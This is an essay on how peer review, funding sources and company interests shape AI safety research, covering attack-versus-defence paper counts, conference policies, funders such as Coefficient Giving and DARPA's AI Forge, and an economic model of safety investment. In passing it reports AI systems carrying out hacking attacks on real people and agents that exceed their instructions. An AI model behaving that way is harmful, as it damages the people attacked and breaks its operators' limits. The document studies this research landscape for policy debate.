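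Some people would go further and have reviewers check only whether a paper is correct, leaving readers to judge its importance. The journal PLOS One works this way. Beygelzimer and colleagues invite debate on the idea, though they see value in the present system. The experiments support the idea to some extent, because reviewers disagree on questions like importance. But a conference that accepted every sound paper would no longer help readers decide what to read.

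### Paper counts, luck and citations

Noise in peer review matters much more when someone's career depends on the decision. Employers and admissions committees can't read every candidate's work closely, so they count papers at leading conferences. Cortes and Lawrence warn that companies have begun to use the same count in performance reviews. The count is least reliable for young researchers, who have too few papers for luck to average out. One of Price's papers was rejected three times before a leading theory conference accepted it and named it the best student paper.

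Early luck can also compound, which sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. A student whose borderline paper is accepted is more likely to win a fellowship or a job at a well-equipped laboratory. The job brings more computing power and stronger collaborators, which help with the next paper. A student whose equally good paper is narrowly rejected has to spend the following months revising it.

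Some evidence suggests that success persists. Among researchers who published their first paper as lead author at a leading conference in 2015, citations to their 2016–17 papers correlated at 0.55 with citations to their 2018–20 papers (on a logarithmic scale). Both cumulative advantage and lasting differences in ability would produce such a correlation, and we cannot tell from it how much each contributes.

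Citations are even more unequal than paper counts. Twelve leading conferences in machine learning, vision, language and robotics published 5,155 papers in 2016. The top 1%, or about 52 papers, drew 52.7% of the citations, and a single paper drew 11.6%. The bottom half shared 2.8%. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) found that the bottom half of papers at ten computer-systems conferences drew between 9% and 17% of citations. The gap is large, although pooling twelve conferences of different popularity probably makes machine learning look somewhat more unequal than it is.

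*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) found that citations at most leading AI conferences were spread most evenly around 2019–2021 and then became more concentrated again. NeurIPS was often among the most unequal conferences.

### Why short projects are attractive

A student's topic has to fit the grant that pays for it, but the student can usually still choose between one long project and several short ones. Suppose every finished paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. A student who spends two years on one paper has a 50% chance of having nothing accepted. If the student writes four papers in that time, and the acceptance decisions are independent, that chance falls to one in sixteen. The short projects are safer for the student even if the long one would have been more useful.

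Long projects also carry a greater risk that somebody else publishes first. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to reject a paper because of similar work that appeared after 1 March, about two months before the 6 May deadline for full papers (NeurIPS, *Call For Papers 2026*). A group that has worked on a problem for two years therefore has no such protection against a rival paper from February.

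However, citations are distributed extremely unequally, which gives researchers a reason to attempt something ambitious. One paper that everybody uses can do more for a career than twenty that nobody reads. Established professors can take that risk, but a student who needs a job in three years often can't, particularly as nobody can reliably predict which papers will become influential.

Reviewers look for something new, which puts replications and negative results at a disadvantage. A successful replication confirms what reviewers already believed, and when one fails, they may suspect that the replicators made a mistake. A negative result raises the same doubt, since the idea may have failed only because the researchers tested it badly, and ruling that out takes many more experiments. Reviewers also tend to prefer complicated new methods to simple ones that work equally well.

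This matters for safety because developers need to know which safeguards don't work. If a student tested a published method for reducing falsehoods and found that it does nothing for newer models, the result would be useful to anyone planning to rely on the method, but it would be hard to publish. The paper would be much easier to publish if the failure looked like a discovery, such as a new trick that makes the safeguard fail.

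### Attack and defence papers in AI security

AI security offers a rough test of whether researchers prefer the easier kind of paper. An attack paper shows how to make a system misbehave or leak private data, while a defence paper proposes a way to prevent this. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research. After duplicates were removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

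Zhang gives several reasons why attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack needs to succeed only once, against one model, and each new chatbot provides a new target. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who know about it, without making the system slower or less useful. A later paper may then break the defence and make it look worthless. Turning a defence into a working product can also require engineering that a university group cannot do.

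The pattern varies a great deal between conferences, however.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 1.12 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |

The three general machine-learning conferences lean slightly towards defence. If their reviewers strongly favoured quick demonstrations of failure, we would expect a lean towards attacks instead. A defence paper proposes a new method and tries to improve a score, which is the usual kind of paper at these conferences. The fields that lean heavily towards attacks are security and computer vision, where fooling image classifiers became a popular research topic.

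The overall ratio also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defences, and without it the ratio would be 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer) instead would raise the ratio to 1.92, because that review cites 162 defences. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys. The average ratio was 2.15 in the 15 for which it could be calculated, but many of those surveys are about a particular kind of attack.

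Even if there are reliably more papers on attacks than on defences, the imbalance might be healthy. Researchers have to know how a system fails before they can protect it, and a defence built too early may protect against the wrong thing. Zhang accepts this for new areas but points out that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when some kinds of attack were already well understood. A second objection is that good defences exist but companies keep them private or find them too costly to install. In that case, better engineering would do more for security than more defence papers.

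The study is modest evidence that the rewards shape this part of safety research, because it counts papers that reviewers of the literature chose to cite, and we do not know how many defence papers conferences turned down. We can also learn little from it about alignment or other safety work outside security. Its most useful finding is probably the difference between communities, which suggests that the same kind of work can do well at one conference and badly at another.

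### Attempts to change the rewards

NeurIPS has tried to make authors think about harm. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist covering ethics, social impact and reproducibility. It no longer requires a separate impact section, but in its 2026 handbook it still asks authors to consider possible harms and tells reviewers to reward honesty about them. Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection.

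Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers can only give advice, but the conference chairs may reject a paper in extreme cases. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so reviewers did share some idea of what to look for, but they disagreed about most of the flagged papers. This is a rare measurement of how consistently reviewers apply the ethics rules, but researchers may never think about those rules when choosing a topic.

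Other changes accommodate work that ordinary reviewing tends to neglect. Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2026 could label a paper as a negative result, or as a risky idea with only preliminary evidence, so that reviewers would judge it accordingly, though the conference expects the bar for both to be high. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page also lists a separate call for reproducibility work. In its journal track announcement, NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three journals, about one for every 90 papers in the main track. These journals review submissions all year, so authors don't have to meet the conference deadline.

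NeurIPS now also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. Someone who thinks the field is neglecting a risk can make the case there without first creating a benchmark. But in 2025, the track's first year, NeurIPS accepted 40 of about 496 eligible position papers, or 8%, a third of the rate in the main track, so a student trying to build a publication record would still be better off with an ordinary paper.

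Reviewing itself brings little reward, and conferences have started to punish people who do it badly. NeurIPS now withholds the reviews of an author's own paper until that author has finished reviewing other people's. In 2025 it also rejected papers in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* calls that trial a success and extends similar penalties to area chairs, but gives no measurements of whether reviews improved. The 2025 chairs also noticed that some reviewers had begun raising their scores just to end long arguments with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair.

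Conferences have been cautious about AI-written papers. In 2026, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-written. Because detectors make mistakes, it let the area chairs decide what to do about those reviews. Invented references were easier to prove. At least three people checked each suspicious paper, and ICLR rejected papers with confirmed fakes. This partly explains why it rejected an unusually large share of papers for rule violations, about 4%.

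NeurIPS has a looser rule. Authors must describe AI use that is an important or unusual part of their method, but needn't mention help with grammar or basic coding. An AI system cannot be an author. Neither conference limits how much of a paper AI may write, so their rules discourage careless use of AI more than they discourage writing many papers with it. A researcher who checks the output properly can still use AI to produce more papers, and hiring committees that count papers will reward this.

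NeurIPS may also reject both submissions from the same authors if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. This discourages splitting one project into several thin papers, but it does little to change why authors want so many papers. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* proposes separating publication from career credit, which conferences now give authors at the same time.

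## Who pays for the research, and does the money steer the topics?

Researchers need funding to attempt long or unfashionable projects. Universities pay most professors to teach, but outside grants cover much of the cost of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, computing and travel. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Public bodies and non-profits had funded about half of the papers, companies had funded about a tenth, and the remaining 40% named no outside funder. Some of that 40% probably came from company staff, who often have no funder to thank because their employer paid for everything.

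### Government science and defence agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic computer science at American universities. Professors submit proposals in response to a published call, other researchers review them, and NSF staff decide which to fund. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on its main safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). A project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if the researchers also tested their ideas on a real system.

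Under this programme, NSF would not fund research on defending systems against attackers or projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned budget. NSF barred the foundation's employees from taking part in any proposal.

Defence agencies usually choose the problem themselves and expect results sooner. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is setting up a programme called AI Forge with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will pay university teams to work on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, meaning ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last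 up to a year. The agency expects to restrict key staff to US citizens and permanent residents, and universities must agree to share the resulting intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under an open-source licence.

Companies helped to set the topics for DARPA's AI Forge programme. DARPA drew up the list of research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private industry underfunds these problems because they lack an "immediate commercial payoff". The agency plans to revise the list every six months, so it could change many times during a single doctorate. As of August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

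### Foundations

Coefficient Giving is the largest foundation in AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It funds university research and whole organisations, including their salaries and computing. Its staff find most grants through their own research rather than open applications.

Coefficient Giving can approve grants quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. Larger grants tend to run for two or three years. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, is due to receive more than $70 million over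 two years.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, works more like a government agency. Its 2026 safety call invited proposals for projects lasting one to three years, with budgets of either up to $1 million or $1–5 million. The proposals had to fit the foundation's published research agenda.

Some donors let other people choose what to fund. Manifund gives individual experts, whom it calls regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they like. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that four regrantors made in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with a new alignment organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This is a single success that Manifund chose for a fundraising appeal, but it shows how a small funder can support a group before a large one is ready to.

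### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself and also funds outside research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, foundations and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round. Staff shortlisted 101 proposals and the coalition funded 60. The funding totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

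The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* required applicants to show that their idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and that their team could carry it out. Shortlisted researchers then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an adviser from the institute. Most projects last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, which is awkward for a small group without savings. Each member of the funding coalition may score proposals by its own criteria, so a company that contributes can have some say in what its money supports.

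The UK AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It asks in *Grants* for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so it wants its money to change what researchers do.

### Company grants, fellowships and computing credits

Companies may give a professor a gift with no formal conditions, often enough to pay for one student for a year. They also award fellowships to named doctoral students, typically covering a stipend and tuition for a year or two. Company researchers generally choose the recipients from short proposals, sometimes after a university has nominated the candidates.

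Computing credits are particularly useful to academics who want to train or adapt models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with downloadable weights. The company suggests research directions but welcomes other ideas. The credits can only be spent on Tinker, its own service for adapting models, so a researcher cannot use them to hire a student or buy hardware.

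Company money often comes with lighter formal conditions than a government grant. But a professor who hopes for another gift next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there mentions it.

### What a doctoral student costs

Suppose an adviser's grant at an American university pays for a doctoral student's $45,000 stipend, $5,000 health insurance and $20,000 tuition each year. The university also charges the grant overhead for buildings and administration. If overhead is 60% of the stipend and insurance, it adds $30,000, which brings the total to $100,000 a year. These figures are illustrative, and real costs vary a great deal between universities.

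One of NSF's smaller safety grants provides $800,000 over three years. Supporting two such students for that time would cost $600,000, leaving $200,000 for computing, travel, part of the adviser's summer salary and the overhead on all of these. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so the grant would run out about halfway through and the adviser would need to win another.

Suppose one of the students wants language models to state fewer falsehoods. A method that warns users when the model is likely to be wrong would fit the NSF call well. A method that works mainly by making the model more accurate at ordinary tasks would fall outside the call, as would a study of how attackers trick a model into repeating lies. The student might be able to do some of the excluded work anyway, since professors have a fair amount of freedom once they hold a grant, but the adviser still has to report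 progress on what the proposal promised.

A student who wins a personal fellowship has much more freedom to choose a topic, and one who teaches for pay has somewhat more, though less time for research. For other students, the choice of topic starts when the adviser decides which funding call to answer, sometimes before the student has applied to the university.

### How much money goes to safety

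The best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of private funders compiled largely from public information. The table gives its figures for the nine funders with clear entries.

| Funder | Description | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
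| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund financed by Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with several donors | None | $20 million |
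| Manifund | Regranting platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation | None | $4 million |

The rows add up to $541 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. Many entries are rough. For instance, the 2026 figure for Longview is double its total for the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals include policy work and training, so considerably less goes to research.

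On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 74% of the money in 2025. Its own total for that year is lower, at $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, which would make its share 71%. In 2026 its share should fall to about 56%, although it is giving far more, because other donors' giving is growing even faster. The top three funders would together supply 90%.

AI research as a whole is much less concentrated. Gnewuch and Ruas traced funders through citations and found that the most frequently mentioned, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, had only 3% of the mentions. Mentions and money are different measures, but that difference could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

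Public programmes dedicated to safety are small by comparison. In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards from its safety programme, and the £27 million for the Alignment Project includes private contributions. Governments probably fund more safety research than this through general computer science grants, but nobody seems to have calculated the total.

### When a funder changes its plans

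In an extreme case, a safety benchmark competition lost its prize money when FTX collapsed in 2022. More often, funders change their minds. When the UK AI Security Institute announced its 60 alignment grants, it told researchers that applications for the next round would open in the summer. According to its web page *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A group that had spent the spring preparing an application would have to adapt it to a different call or look elsewhere for funding.

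Political priorities also affect what public agencies fund. NSF has archived its 2023 safety call. In July 2026 it opened a programme on preparing scientific datasets for use with AI, which Lewis-Burke Associates' *NSF Launches the AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery Program to Advance AI-Ready Datasets* (2026) describes as part of NSF's work on the administration's AI priorities. Safety research continues under AI Forge, but mostly as national security research. Moving from the 2023 call to AI Forge is fairly easy for an academic who studies robustness, but would be harder for one who studies how medical software fails or who employs students from abroad.

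A change at Coefficient Giving would have much larger effects. Cutting its 2026 giving by a tenth would remove $100 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact together expect to give. Organisations that expand quickly on its money take on salaries and leases that few other donors could cover. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of a three-year, $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

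Research organisations gain less from having several funders if the same large funder is among them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. Losing any of the three would hurt FAR.AI, but the two smaller funders could hardly replace the largest.

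### Do companies influence the research they fund?

Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers funded by public bodies or non-profits and 10 for papers with no stated funder. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

One of the study's headline findings, that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact compared with 4% of those with other funding, is less reliable. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the company-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, so a paper in the second group needed over 300 more citations to count. The ratio also tends to fall as a group gets bigger, and the second group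 was five times the size of the first. The medians are a fairer comparison. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and says this explains 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

The differences in subject matter were small. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while papers with public or non-profit funding leaned towards theory. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was stronger in the other two groups. If companies are pulling academic AI research towards their own interests, the effect is barely visible in these broad categories.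 The categories would not reveal a shift within one field, such as from studying a model's dangers to improving its defences.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that industry influence is common and rarely involves fraud. They base this on past examples, mostly from social media, tobacco and medicine, and do not measure how often each kind of influence occurs.

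In industrial selection, a company funds honest researchers whose methods or interests happen to suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. For example, makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats supported scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and some of these scientists became leaders in the field. In industrial distraction, a company funds sound research on other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise and obesity. Social media companies similarly funded or assisted research on discouraging users from sharing false stories, which directs attention to users and away from the design of the platform.

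Companies can also control access to what researchers want to study. In one large project on Facebook and elections, every experimental design needed Meta's approval. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Safety researchers who need a frontier company's unreleased models similarly depend on the company's permission.

Many of these relationships are hard to see from outside. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. We can't calculate a rate of non-disclosure from these figures, because one counts people and the other counts papers. They do suggest that a study based on acknowledgements, such as Gnewuch and Ruas's, misses some company funding.

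### A comparison from social media research

Several of the same researchers later tried to measure the problem. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the papers' 1,210 authors, they looked for recent funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, or joint work with their staff. They checked the funding and employment by hand.

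They found such a tie for at least one author on 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Most authors had no ties, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company support and collaboration. Of 80 academics who had edited these papers, 34% also had ties. The public records used to find ties captured only 14% of the company-funded years listed on the editors' CVs, so the true number of ties is probably higher. However, a single paper with a company employee counts as a tie, and many such collaborations may have had little influence.

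To look for an effect on topics, the researchers sorted the papers into five clusters by the sources they cited. Papers with company ties were unusually common in the cluster on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the one on platform dynamics. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that focuses on users. Ties were about as common as expected in the other three clusters, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. The mental health result fits the theory less well, because that topic includes some of the most damaging accusations against these companies. The clusters were also small, with 31 to 82 papers each.

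### Steering, selection and shared opportunities

A link between a funder and a topic can arise in at least three ways. The funder may steer researchers into work they would not otherwise have done. It may fund people who already wanted to do that work. Or the funder and the researchers may be responding to the same opportunity, such as a new kind of model that anyone interested in AI would want to study.

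Each explanation predicts something different about timing. If funders steer researchers' choice of topic, researchers should change topics after they get the money, and similar researchers without it should not. If funders select researchers for their existing interests, the winners should have been working on the topic before they got the money. If funders and researchers are all following the same opportunity, unfunded researchers should move towards the topic at about the same time as funded ones.

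Neither count of papers can show whether the money steers topics, because neither follows the same people before and after a grant. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether company ties changed anyone's priorities, or whether the ties helped researchers become prominent or companies were attracted to researchers who already were. Support is concentrated on a few authors, which suggests somewhat more strongly that companies select particular researchers than that they steer the field broadly, but a company could also strongly influence a small group.

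Funders can change what a field studies by choosing whom to support, even if no researcher switches topics. Imagine 100 researchers who each write one paper a year, half of them on platform design and half on user behaviour. A company funds 20 of the second group, and the money lets each of them write two. There are now 70 papers a year on user behaviour and still 50 on design, so the share on user behaviour has risen from 50% to 58%. The funded researchers will also find it easier to get jobs and train students, which widens the gap later.

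A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The Alignment Project would suit this, since it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If the other 41 teams continued alignment research with other funding, the grants mostly went to people who would have done it anyway, but if they returned to other subjects, the grants changed what people worked on. With so few teams the result would be imprecise, but still better evidence than any count of acknowledgements.

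For a student paid from an adviser's grant, steering is almost built in. It is less obvious for a senior professor with several possible funders, who can often find one that wants what the professor already planned to do. (Applicants may also just describe the same work in the funder's terms.)

### Does philanthropic money skew topics too?

Most worry about funding concerns companies, but the argument about selection applies to foundations too. Coefficient Giving's staff think that AI may transform the world within a few years and pose catastrophic risks, and they naturally favour people who take that possibility seriously. The foundation also supports much of what surrounds the research. It has paid for training courses, Epoch AI's statistics and part of NSF's safety programme, and it is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy. Someone new to the field could hear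 the same priorities from all of these and take them for independent opinions.

Some evidence suggests that a large funder's preferences influence which research gets done. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% of the money, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the foundation's spending on technical alignment and oversight that year at about $12 million. Together these amounts slightly exceed $28 million, so the analyses must have classified some grants differently. Both are also far below the $168 million that the foundation reports for 2024, which includes security and field-building. Still, a researcher seeking funding that year would have had good reason to propose an evaluation.

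Defenders of this spending reply that a foundation is supposed to favour neglected topics. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have weaker incentives to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, particularly when the benefits are spread widely or are slow to arrive. If company money already steers the field towards some topics, philanthropic money for others may leave it better balanced. A foundation also has no product to protect, and outsiders could count Open Philanthropy's grants only because it published them.

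The topics have also become broader. According to Longterm Wiki, the foundation's 2025 call for technical proposals offered about $40 million, more than the total in the analysis of its 2024 grants, for work across 21 research areas. The Alignment Project, in which Coefficient Giving is not a named partner, funded economists and mathematicians as well as machine-learning researchers.

These replies are fairly convincing on the choice of broad subjects, but weaker on the risk that one funder is wrong. Because reviewers make different mistakes, a good paper rejected by one conference can be accepted by the next. A project that needs $20 million, however, may have nowhere else to go if Coefficient Giving turns it down. Because Coefficient Giving expects powerful AI soon, it might also neglect slow, fundamental work, although it has a separate team for short timelines and spreads its other teams'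 grants across different possibilities.

New donors should reduce this dependence, but some are less independent of the companies than others. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to become one of the largest donors, holds much of its wealth in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's work on AI risks.

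## What do AI companies choose to study and to publish?

Besides funding outside researchers, frontier companies employ their own safety researchers. These employees can study models that nobody outside the company has seen, but the company decides which problems they work on and how much of their work to publish.

### What a company gains from safety research

Safety research helps companies make products that people will pay for. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents legal advice or an agent that deletes the wrong files, so part of safety research is ordinary product development. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, describes a single team that both studies the risks of AI models and works on the "ideal persona" for Claude, the company's assistant.

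Research can also prevent scandals, or explain them afterwards. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have recently put a lot of effort into investigating misbehaviour by AI systems, including hacking attacks on real people and systems. The researchers try to find out why a model acted as it did, and their investigations give the company something to tell the public.

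Companies also have laws to follow and promises of their own to keep. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses). The method would test filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and finished in October 2026.

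A serious safety programme also helps with hiring, because many skilled researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a foundation concerned with AI risk to a job helping to design Claude's character. Once such people join, their convictions can affect what the company studies. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster). Some of its work, such as theory on how a weak judge could supervise a debate between much stronger AI systems, would be hard to justify by short-term revenue.

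These motives all favour research on jailbreaks or on agents that exceed their instructions, because failures there would annoy customers, attract regulators and worry staff. Companies have much less reason to study the harm a product does while working as intended, for instance by keeping lonely users talking for hours. A company that studied this carefully might produce evidence for people who want to sue it. Companies also gain little from research that would help all their rivals equally, or that protects people who will never be customers. Staff who fear a catastrophe do some of this neglected research, but they have no special reason to study biased hiring software.

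### A model of the incentives

Economic theory can make some of this more precise. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly. Everyone maximises profit, and the decisions come in a fixed order:

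1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Safety training means collecting more examples and training on them. If *s* is the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's product, its cost per unit is

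c = a + b/s^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The amount of data is s = k + n^ρ, where *k* is the firm's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for booking travel than the agency's own.

The provider may underinvest because it pays for its safety work before the bargaining starts. A safer model saves every firm money, but the provider recovers only part of the saving through higher fees. Suppose there are *m* firms, each paying a flat subscription, and they still do some safety training themselves. The provider then chooses

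n = (φmρr)^(1/(1−ρ))

where φ is its bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *r* is what a safety example costs a firm divided by what it costs the provider. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit follows the same formula without φ.

For example, with ten firms, equal costs, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the best amount for the industry is 25 units (5 squared), but the provider chooses 6.25 (2.5 squared). All the firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains alone.

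The products don't necessarily become less safe as a result. In this case each firm aims for a fixed total of safety data and collects whatever the provider doesn't. If that total is 8 units, each firm collects 5.5 itself when it could have collected 3, and the industry spends roughly a tenth more for the same level of safety. Safety can still fall short when it would be best for the provider to collect all the data.

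Competition, however, leads the firms to invest more in safety than they would if they could coordinate. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, which is good for the firm but not for the industry's total profit. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

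Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce. The main model also has a single provider with no reputation to lose, although an extension in which the provider is liable for accidents gives similar results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell chatbots to the public under their own names, so they probably have more reason than this provider to prevent embarrassing errors. The incentive to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed outsiders could be much weaker, because the victims would not be paying fees that rise when the model gets safer.

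### Topics that companies favour and neglect

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on which safety problems companies have written about. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and then a language model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. Most of their counts credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

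One of their tables lists 255 corporate safety papers beside 1,272 papers labelled "all generative AI", and 438 academic ones beside 3,140. This appears to give shares of 20% and 14%, which are too high. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers, exactly what one gets by adding the two rows together, so the row labelled "all" must leave out the safety papers. The correct shares are about 17% for companies and 12% for universities. (A footnote in the paper says 16% and 12%.)

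Companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment or testing and evaluation, and both areas grew quickly. The alignment category is broad. It includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and much of that is also product work. Companies gave less attention to bias than they once had, and consistently little to policy or to the effects of products on society. They also published very little on the safety of agents.

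Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to risks in real-world use. The last column of the table shows the academic count divided by the corporate count.

| Subject | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic papers per corporate paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
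| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies were particularly unlikely to write about misinformation and medicine. The share of their papers about factual and coding errors was roughly twice that of universities, which makes sense because these errors make a product less useful. But the overall difference is small, as these subjects accounted for 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. Neither group had a paper on users becoming addicted to a chatbot or forming a relationship with one. Commercial motives can't be the main reason that university researchers neglected these problems.

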